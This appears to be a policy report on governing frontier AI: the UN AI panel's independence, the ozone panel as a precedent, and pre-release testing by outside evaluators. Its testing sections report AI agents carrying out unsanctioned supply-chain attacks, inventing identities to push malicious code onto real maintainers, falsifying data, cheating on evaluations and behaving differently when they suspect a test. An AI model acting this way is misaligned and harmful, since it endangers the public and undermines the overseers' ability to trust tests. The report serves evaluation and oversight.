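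Another new UN body openly gives companies seats. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission planned its first meeting for 8 July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as co-chairs. According to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, its members include Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia. Benioff said its agenda was to build AI infrastructure, speed up AI's use in health and education, and ensure trust and safety. Company executives seem less of a problem on a commission that mainly promotes the technology than on a panel that assesses it. But the two bodies overlap. The ITU helped select the UN Panel and supplies some of its staff, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the Panel while its chief executive co-chairs the commission.

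### Who pays, and the dispute over independence

The General Assembly created the UN Panel without a new budget. In the resolution, it told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary, public contributions. When Guterres presented the 40 names, a journalist pointed out that the UN itself was talking about running out of money in July. According to a UN transcript, Guterres expected to find plenty of possible funding for a cause of global interest. In June, Bengio was still asking member states to pay for more in-person meetings, after one in Madrid had helped members agree on a structure for their first report.

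The donors so far, listed in the panel's preliminary report of July 2026, are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. A week after the report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that naming donors was not enough. The panel's report did not state how much each had given, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. It also contained no declarations of interests from individual members.

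The critics, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, added that none of this was evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They objected to the panel asking the public to trust it because its members were scientists. They thought climate science had already shown that this was not enough. Dignum had a stake in the panel's success, having served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating it.

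Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but bases its own claims about what AI can do largely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them. The report did not explain how the panel had corrected for this. This seems a more serious criticism than the one about donors, because even if the panel removed every company employee and returned every donation, it would still depend on the industry for most of what it knew about the newest models.

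They also asked why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms that existing systems cause. Those priorities resemble the research interests of some prominent members. This may be because people who study a danger closely have good reasons to take it seriously, but the panel could settle the question by explaining how it chose and ranked its topics.

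Tucker and colleagues made five proposals, three for the panel itself and two for the member states and the UN secretariat. The panel should explain its method for reaching conclusions, publish records of its deliberations, and show disagreements openly. For the UN and its members, they recommended:

- full public declarations of interests from all members, and the amounts and conditions of all donations;
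- a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when a member must step aside;
- pooled funding, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular piece of work;
- a firm separation between the panel's scientific work and the UN digital office, which coordinates its secretariat and has policy aims of its own.

Ressa gave the fullest defence of the panel's independence at the June briefing, before this criticism was made. Ressa and Bengio had also described how members could record a dissent, and Bengio reported that nobody had needed to. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its members had full discretion over the report's contents. The organisation's FAQ is fairly reassuring about the relationship with the UN, stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. None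 of these answers meets the request for members' declarations or the amounts of donations.

The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. A tie to a developer's funder is weaker than a job at the developer, but it is much harder for an outsider to notice, which strengthens the case for publishing details of the money as well as the donors' names.

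### How other bodies disclose interests

Tucker and colleagues compare how three organizations handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

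The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024) applies to its chair, other senior leaders, and the authors responsible for the content of reports. The test is whether a situation "could lead a reasonable person to question" the IPCC's work, and perhaps dismiss it, simply because of a conflict. The policy therefore covers appearances as well as actual bias. Under the policy, a potential conflict is not automatically a real one, since people declare interests so that someone else can judge them.

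Experts may be more candid about a spouse's shares or a consulting contract if their declarations are confidential, and some good candidates might refuse to serve if they were not. But confidentiality only works if outsiders trust the people who read the declarations. The IPCC has a standing committee that applies a written policy, while the EMA makes its experts' declarations public. Members of the UN Panel also disclose their interests, but the panel has no such committee and the public cannot see the declarations.

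How much an expert should have to disclose probably depends on what the body decides. An IPCC report summarises thousands of studies, and no single company's product depends on it. When the EMA evaluates a medicine, the result may move the owner's share price, so the public has good reason to want to know which experts have worked for that company. The UN Panel's annual review is closer to the IPCC's work. A body that tested a developer's unreleased model and advised on whether it was safe to launch would be much closer to the EMA, and confidential declarations would be hard to justify there.

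### The ozone panel, where industry has seats

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its member countries must review the treaty's limits at least every four years in light of current science, technology and economics. They therefore needed people who could judge whether, and how soon, an industry could do without a given chemical. A first group of technical experts reported in 1989, and the member countries have kept a technology panel ever since.

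The panel has about 20 members and a set of *technical options committees* beneath it, each of which covers an area such as refrigeration, foams or fire suppression. The committees do most of the detailed work. Under terms of reference that the parties revised in 2012, appointment works like this:

1. The panel publishes a list of the expertise it lacks.
2. Governments nominate people, who may work for a company, a university, a public agency or themselves.
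3. The annual meeting of the parties appoints the panel's members and the committees' co-chairs, for up to four years at a time.
4. The co-chairs appoint the other committee members, after consulting the panel and the candidate's government.

About half the ozone panel's members should come from developing countries. Like members of the UN Panel, they all serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from whoever nominated them. They file a declaration of interests every year, which the ozone treaty's secretariat posts on its website. A member with a conflict may have to sit out part of the work. The ozone panel admits more people with commercial interests than the UN Panel does, but discloses more about them.

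The electronics industry shows why company engineers were useful. In the 1980s manufacturers washed newly soldered circuit boards in a solvent called CFC-113, and American military specifications effectively required them to. An atmospheric chemist could explain what CFC-113 did to the ozone layer but not whether a telephone exchange would fail if its maker stopped using it. Engineers from companies such as AT&T and Northern Telecom could test the alternatives on their own production lines. Northern Telecom found it could change the soldering process so that most boards needed no washing, and it had stopped using the solvent by early 1992.

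Findings like these changed the treaty. The original agreement of 1987 would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century. In 1989 the technical experts reported that industry could cut CFC use by about 95% by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Worsening news about the ozone layer gave governments a reason to act, but the technical assessments let them set a date without fearing shortages in refrigeration and hospitals.

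Many of the engineers worked for companies that used CFCs but did not make them, which helped. An electronics manufacturer needed clean circuit boards and had no particular reason to prefer CFC-113 for cleaning them. Once a ban looked likely, anyone with a good substitute also had an incentive to show that it worked. Industry's judgement still had limits. Some of the replacements it favoured were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties had to agree to cut those as well.

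### The exemptions for methyl bromide

The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pumped into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except where the parties agreed that a use was "critical". A grower who wanted an exemption applied to their government, which could pass the request on to the parties. The methyl bromide committee assessed whether the grower had a technically and economically feasible alternative, the ozone panel recommended an amount, and the parties made the decision.

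For 2005, the United States asked to use the gas at about 39% of its 1991 level. The treaty had already required developed countries to get down to 30% by 2003, so the request would have meant using more of the gas after the official end date than before it. The European Union and environmental groups objected, and the parties' meeting in November 2003 ended without agreement. At an extraordinary meeting the following March, the parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes, or 35% of its 1991 level. New production could supply no more than 30% of the 1991 level, and the rest had to come from stocks. The American share made up about two-thirds of all exemptions for 2005. Later in 2004, the parties adopted more detailed procedures for the committee to judge requests.

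The question itself was harder than the one about circuit boards. Whether an alternative to methyl bromide works depends on the soil, the climate and the pest, so a successful trial in Spain is weak evidence that it will work in Florida. Much of the evidence came from growers who wanted the exemption. Whether an alternative is "economically feasible" is also partly a political judgement, because somebody has to decide how much income a farmer should lose to protect the ozone layer. An agricultural expert can estimate the loss but has no special authority on whether it is acceptable.

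A joint body on AI would face questions of both kinds. Engineers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from giving instructions for a weapon, and those who built it may have the best ideas about how it could fail. Whether the remaining risk justifies a three-month delay is more like the methyl bromide question, and the developer's answer is worth much less.

### Members, witnesses or outsiders

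Supporters of full membership for developers argue that a panel needs their knowledge during drafting, when an engineer can point out that a proposed test measures the wrong thing. Companies may also find it harder to dismiss conclusions that their own staff helped to reach. The ozone panel's experience supports both arguments, but some of the conditions that helped it are missing in AI. Like a CFC manufacturer, a frontier developer depends on income from the product under examination. The ozone treaty also gave the engineers an agreed goal, whereas governments have not agreed to phase out or slow down anything in AI.

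The UN Panel is weaker evidence for full membership, even though some of its members work for developers. Since they serve in a personal capacity and presumably still owe their employers confidentiality, they can contribute general expertise but not recent internal test results. The panel may not need such results, because its job is to review existing research. But it gets only part of the benefit of including developers, while the public still has reason to question their influence.

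A body could instead treat developers as witnesses, who would supply documents and answer questions but leave before the experts drew their conclusions. The EMA formally allows an expert whose interests rule out full participation to appear as an "expert witness", who gives information and answers questions without joining the deliberations. The UN Panel's arrangement is looser. The resolution lets it consult outside experts informally, and Guterres has invited frontier developers to contribute. The EU raised a drawback of this informality at the June briefing. After Bengio mentioned that the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outsiders, the EU asked how the panel would keep informal consultations transparent and free of bias. Neither co-chair answered that part of the question.

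Applicants supplied much of the evidence on methyl bromide, and the committee often had no independent way to check it. Even a truthful witness can leave out the most important fact, especially if nobody knows to ask about it. Relying on witnesses would therefore work better if the body could also run its own tests on the model and compare the results with what the developer has told it.

Others would keep developers out entirely. The EU's scientific panel on AI bars anyone who works for or has a contract with a company that provides AI models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties defends strict exclusion in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, partly on legal grounds. It argues that companies will successfully challenge decisions in court if the experts behind them are not objectively impartial, as happened recently in a pharmaceuticals case. It also argues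 that AI companies have spent years building influence over think tanks and universities, so officials cannot manage conflicts one by one.

If the second argument is right and industry money has spread through the universities, exclusion would also be hard to carry out. A ban on employees and contractors would still admit many people with less visible ties, while a ban on everyone who has ever taken a company grant might leave too few experts. The ozone panel would have struggled under either rule, since hardly anyone outside the electronics industry knew how to clean a circuit board without CFC-113. The UN Panel would lose fairly little by excluding company staff. It would lose four members from the US companies, or about eight under the broader count, and it had more than 2,500 other applicants to choose from.

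A body that examines unreleased models should probably hear the developer's engineers as witnesses but give them no part in the verdict on their own product. Rival developers are poor substitutes, because they would gain from a competitor's delay and could learn its secrets. The ozone panel's experience suggests including engineers at the banks, hospitals and power companies that use the models, a group that AI proposals have mostly overlooked. These engineers know what happens when a system fails in practice. Like the makers of circuit boards in the ozone case, they want a system that works and have less reason to care who made it.

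## How outside testers get models before release and what they have found

Outsiders need to use a new model themselves to check the developer's account of it. In late 2026, they can usually do so before release only if the developer lets them. The developer chooses the testers, the version they get and the time they have, and then decides whether to release the model. The UK institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly does this work, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It still failed to get at least one important model in September 2026.

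### How GPT-6 Astra reached its outside testers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, along with a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers work by outside testers, including the UK institute, the research groups Apollo Research and SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and four private organisations that specialise in getting round safeguards.

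Outside testing starts with an agreement between the tester and the developer. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can withhold a particular model.

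The developer then decides what form of the model to hand over. The simplest option is an interface like the one customers use, but its safeguards can hide dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run *classifiers*, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be capable of explaining it, so testers need a version without either safeguard to measure what the model can do.

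OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of this kind, known as "helpful-only", and switched off the classifiers while SecureBio measured the model's abilities. SecureBio also got versions with safeguards so it could check whether the safeguards worked. Unlike ordinary users, the four private organisations could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each of their attempts.

Some testers also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning can include suspicions that the model is being tested, or plans to mislead someone. Fewer outsiders see internal documents. OpenAI shared detailed scenarios for biological attacks with a few trusted groups for comment, but published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards.

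Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. OpenAI does not state how long the UK institute had, but the institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The institute could not finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring when working as an agent.

| Tester | Access or conditions | Subject | Main result |
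|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Chain of thought visible, limited time | Unsanctioned attacks, sabotage, how easily humans can monitor the model | Attacks in 60 of 499 simulations, no sabotage of safety research |
| Apollo Research | Near-final version for three days | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards | Biology | Safeguarded version refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
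| Irregular | Sealed test environments without internet access | Hacking | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat no fully hardened target |
| Four private organisations | Feedback on which safeguard blocked them | Ways round the safeguards | None that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure |

The UK institute designed a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. The testers gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated every response Astra got, so it could not reach anything real. It carried out unsanctioned attacks in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). It sometimes invented identities, or made useful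 contributions to a project to win trust before submitting malicious code.

When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. The clearer instruction removed nearly all of the problem, which is encouraging. But the test suggests that Astra sometimes treats a gap in the instructions as permission, and people who set tasks for agents can't list everything an agent shouldn't do.

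It is hard to tell from the test how Astra would behave in the real world, because it often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But other developers' models had attacked parts of real environments after wrongly describing them as simulated. The UK institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

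Apollo had the same difficulty. Astra falsified data far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra's reasoning included mentions of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Given how often this happened and how little time Apollo had, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

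OpenAI summarised these findings in its own card. On 28 September, the UK institute, AISI, reported in a separate post that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of the UK test had left out that comparison, and its overview described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both claims could be true, since OpenAI relied on different tests. But a customer who read the card on release day would not have learned that Astra did worse than its predecessors on the UK test. This is a good reason to let testers publish under their own name, preferably on release day.

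Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote on the release of Astra, which OpenAI decided internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. They knew that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's own rules, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

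### What the UK institute has found in other models

Much of the UK institute's published work is about hacking. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the model's general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

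Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and poorly protected organisations. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

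Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A body that tests a model only once would miss such improvements, so testers probably need continued access while the developer keeps improving the model.

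The tests also go out of date. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the institute had to start building harder ones to measure them properly.

The institute also tests safeguards. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Between one generation of models and the next, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* takes this figure from the institute's first trends report of December 2025. It also reports that testers could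 still get round the safeguards of every system they examined.

In biology and chemistry, the same trends report found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of knowledge and helped non-experts with laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. The institute's newest biology results, from 26 October 2026, concern models that anyone can download. Developers of such models sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. AISI found that this worked for models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities, but that someone could undo the protection by training the model further.

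Other findings are about behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 for signs that it would act against its developer's intentions. In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, because a model can reach the answer without the skill the test is meant to measure.

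### When a test reached real people

Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but more dangerous. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

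The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The investigation found no resulting harm, though the institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

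The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and none of them had broken out of its container. As a trusted partner of the developers, the institute had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where one existed. Nobody had told them to leave the public alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

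Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic described four incidents during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had accidentally connected it to the real internet. These models also ran without the safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests.

The UK institute and Anthropic both studied the July incident further and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or newer models may be more likely to notice a test, which would mean they only look safer. The developer has a reason to prefer the first explanation, so it is useful to have an outside tester with its own copies of the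 records.

After the incident, the institute tightened its network controls and began building monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. The simulated internet in the Astra test avoids the danger altogether, but Astra often suspected it was fake. Testers may have to choose between an environment realistic enough to pass as real and one safe enough for everyone else. A standing joint body would face the same choice and would need security staff as well as scientists.

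### Joint tests and shared questions

Governments have tested models together since 2024. In April that year, the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to run joint tests, share access to models and exchange staff. They published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. These are still the clearest examples of two governments examining an unreleased model together.

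The two bodies published another joint test in July 2026, this time of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. Both governments have an interest in comparing a rival country's model with American ones, so this test is weak evidence that they would still cooperate on testing an unreleased American model.

More countries take part in the exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. In July 2025 its members published an exercise on agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The aim was to improve the methods for testing agents. Without agreed methods, two institutes can test the same model and get results that can't be compared. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice.

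The US centre has also built a test, DualChem, with Scale AI, a private company that makes testing tools for governments and businesses. Published in October 2026, it contains 600 chemistry questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctoral-level knowledge. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon.

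Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts'. Models usually answered even when they identified a risk of misuse. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

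Scale wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice, but a question set can measure this only indirectly. Someone who can't carry out the procedure may get nothing from a correct answer, and even a partly wrong answer may save a skilled person weeks. An uplift study would measure the help better but cost much more.

The partnership divides the work sensibly. The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale supplied people who could write a good test, and officials are to interpret the results and make any policy. The partners keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Scale hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial reason to present the method as a success.

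### The American request to go first

The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on voluntary agreements, as the UK institute does. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and made further ones with developers in May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's task as leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

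Executive order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added another route by telling national security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30-day maximum is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra.

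Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both writes and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu recommends bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they take no money from developers and already have secure facilities. This would make the assessment more independent of the industry but would do less to make it independent of the government, since these centres work under contract to the Department of Defense.

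The order led to a testing framework, which the White House completed by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The government had not published the framework by 10 September, so outsiders could not see what developers agree to by joining.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them, Mint reported, citing Politico. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

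The British were not shut out completely. The record for the most important models of 2026 looks like this:

- **Claude Mythos Preview** (April): the UK institute tested it before general release.
- **Claude Mythos 5.1** (1 September): Anthropic did not provide it.
- **GPT-6 Astra** (3 September): the institute tested it before release.
- **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna** (22 September): the White House reportedly asked the companies to wait for American tests. Neither company had confirmed what it did when the request became public.

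Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the UK institute did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete pointed out that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, so the decision looks more like a general limit on exports than a quarrel with the institute. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models.

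The American request was nominally about the order of testing, but going second could easily mean testing after release. Outside testers may get only a few days with a model, and a developer with a launch date is unlikely to postpone it for a foreign government. After release, the institute can still warn people, but it has lost its best chance to get a flaw fixed beforehand.

The United States dropped the request in October. American developers can now give Britain early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of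 any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

An international body would be at least as vulnerable to losing access to models as Britain's institute. It would need the developer's consent and, in practice, the consent of the government where the developer is based. Britain lost access to one model and had to lobby to keep access to the rest, even though it is a close American ally with a well-funded institute and years of good relations with the companies.

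### Access by law

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring developers to give access to their models. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

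These powers would have been of limited help in a dispute like the one over Mythos 5.1. The Act covers models that developers put on the European market and mostly exempts research and testing before that. The Commission can therefore demand access to a model that Europeans are using, but has much less power over an unreleased one. A model offered only to American organisations would probably fall outside the Act altogether. A developer could also delay scrutiny by releasing its best model in Europe last.

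An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first US state law to require this. An annual audit can reveal whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which a test of a single model can't. But OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone, so a yearly check would come too late for most launches.

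Voluntary access can start before release, and a developer that wants help finding flaws may offer testers a version without safeguards, access to the model's reasoning and its engineers' time. A company forced to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires. But a legal duty still applies when a test is likely to embarrass the company or when the political mood changes. The two would work best together, with a law guaranteeing minimum access before release and voluntary agreements going beyond it. No country that is home to a leading developer has yet passed such a law at the national level.

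### What employees may tell a tester

Even under a generous agreement, testers depend on people inside the company who know which results looked odd and which questions to ask. A dispute at OpenAI showed how insecure those people's jobs can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

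The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, but saw talking to METR as part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

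The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to punish an employee who leaks secrets, and an outside evaluator is not entitled to everything its contacts know. But if Korbak's account is accurate, either a researcher whose work included talking to an evaluator did not know what the company allowed staff to share, or the company decided this afterwards. Either would make other employees more cautious about answering a tester's questions. An access agreement could reduce the problem by naming the staff who may speak to testers, listing what they may share, and giving them somewhere outside the company to go when a manager objects.

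## How well early tests predict consequences

Testers with a few days and an unreleased model can learn how it behaves in a test, but governments want to know about its wider effects, such as whether it will cause more people to fall ill, lose money or change their votes over the next year. Three links connect a test result to these effects, and any of them can fail.

Suppose a model scores well on questions about virology, and officials worry that someone will use it to make a dangerous virus. For the score to predict harm, all of this has to hold:

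1. From test score to real capability: the model must do as well on problems outside the test. It may not, if the questions leaked into its training data, if it cheated, or if real laboratory problems are messier than exam questions.
2. From capability to use by real people: someone must get good advice out of the model, recognise it and carry it out. In practice people ask the wrong questions, believe wrong answers and contaminate their samples.
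3. From use to effect on society: enough people must succeed to make a difference, and nobody else's response may cancel it. A DNA supplier may refuse the order, or the attacker may have been able to manage without AI.

An official who is 80% confident in each of the three links, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 51% confident in the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Predictions can also underestimate harm, when a model causes it in a way that nobody thought to test.

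### What a clean result can rule out

Even the simplest kind of good news, a test in which nothing goes wrong, supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

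(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large number of clean trials the bound is about 3 divided by that number. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. To get the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

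The calculation also makes several assumptions that are often false. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 1,000 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials, for which the bound is about 26%. It also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that the public gets the same version of the model that was tested.

Most importantly, the trials must resemble real use. If a model gets a million requests a day and 1% are of a kind missing from the test, the result puts no limit on how many of those 10,000 requests fail. Attackers deliberately make real use differ from the trials by searching for a request that makes the model fail, then repeating and sharing it.

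The bound also applies only to the number of failures, not their severity. A flattering reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count as one failure, but 300,000 flattering replies would do less damage than one such recipe.

### From a score to an ability

Even inferring a model's ability from its score involves an estimate. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how the American standards institute separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 80%. Its accuracy on the wider population is estimated at 80%, give or take about 5.5 points, and only if the 200 questions were a random sample of that population.

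A test's margin of error does not account for the possibility that its questions measure the wrong thing. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to NIST's draft advice, automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with answers that testers can verify, and less well when humans are part of the process. Most questions about a model's consequences involve humans. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

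### What happens when novices use the model

Uplift studies test the second link directly, though most early ones involved only written or on-screen work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A 2024 trial with 15 teams playing attackers found no significant benefit from adding a language model to web search. OpenAI's trial that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit. A later trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

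The largest figure in the comparison comes from computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the rest had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience. They worked through eight benchmarks, including tests of virology, with mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3. Access to a model made the novices 4.16 times as accurate.

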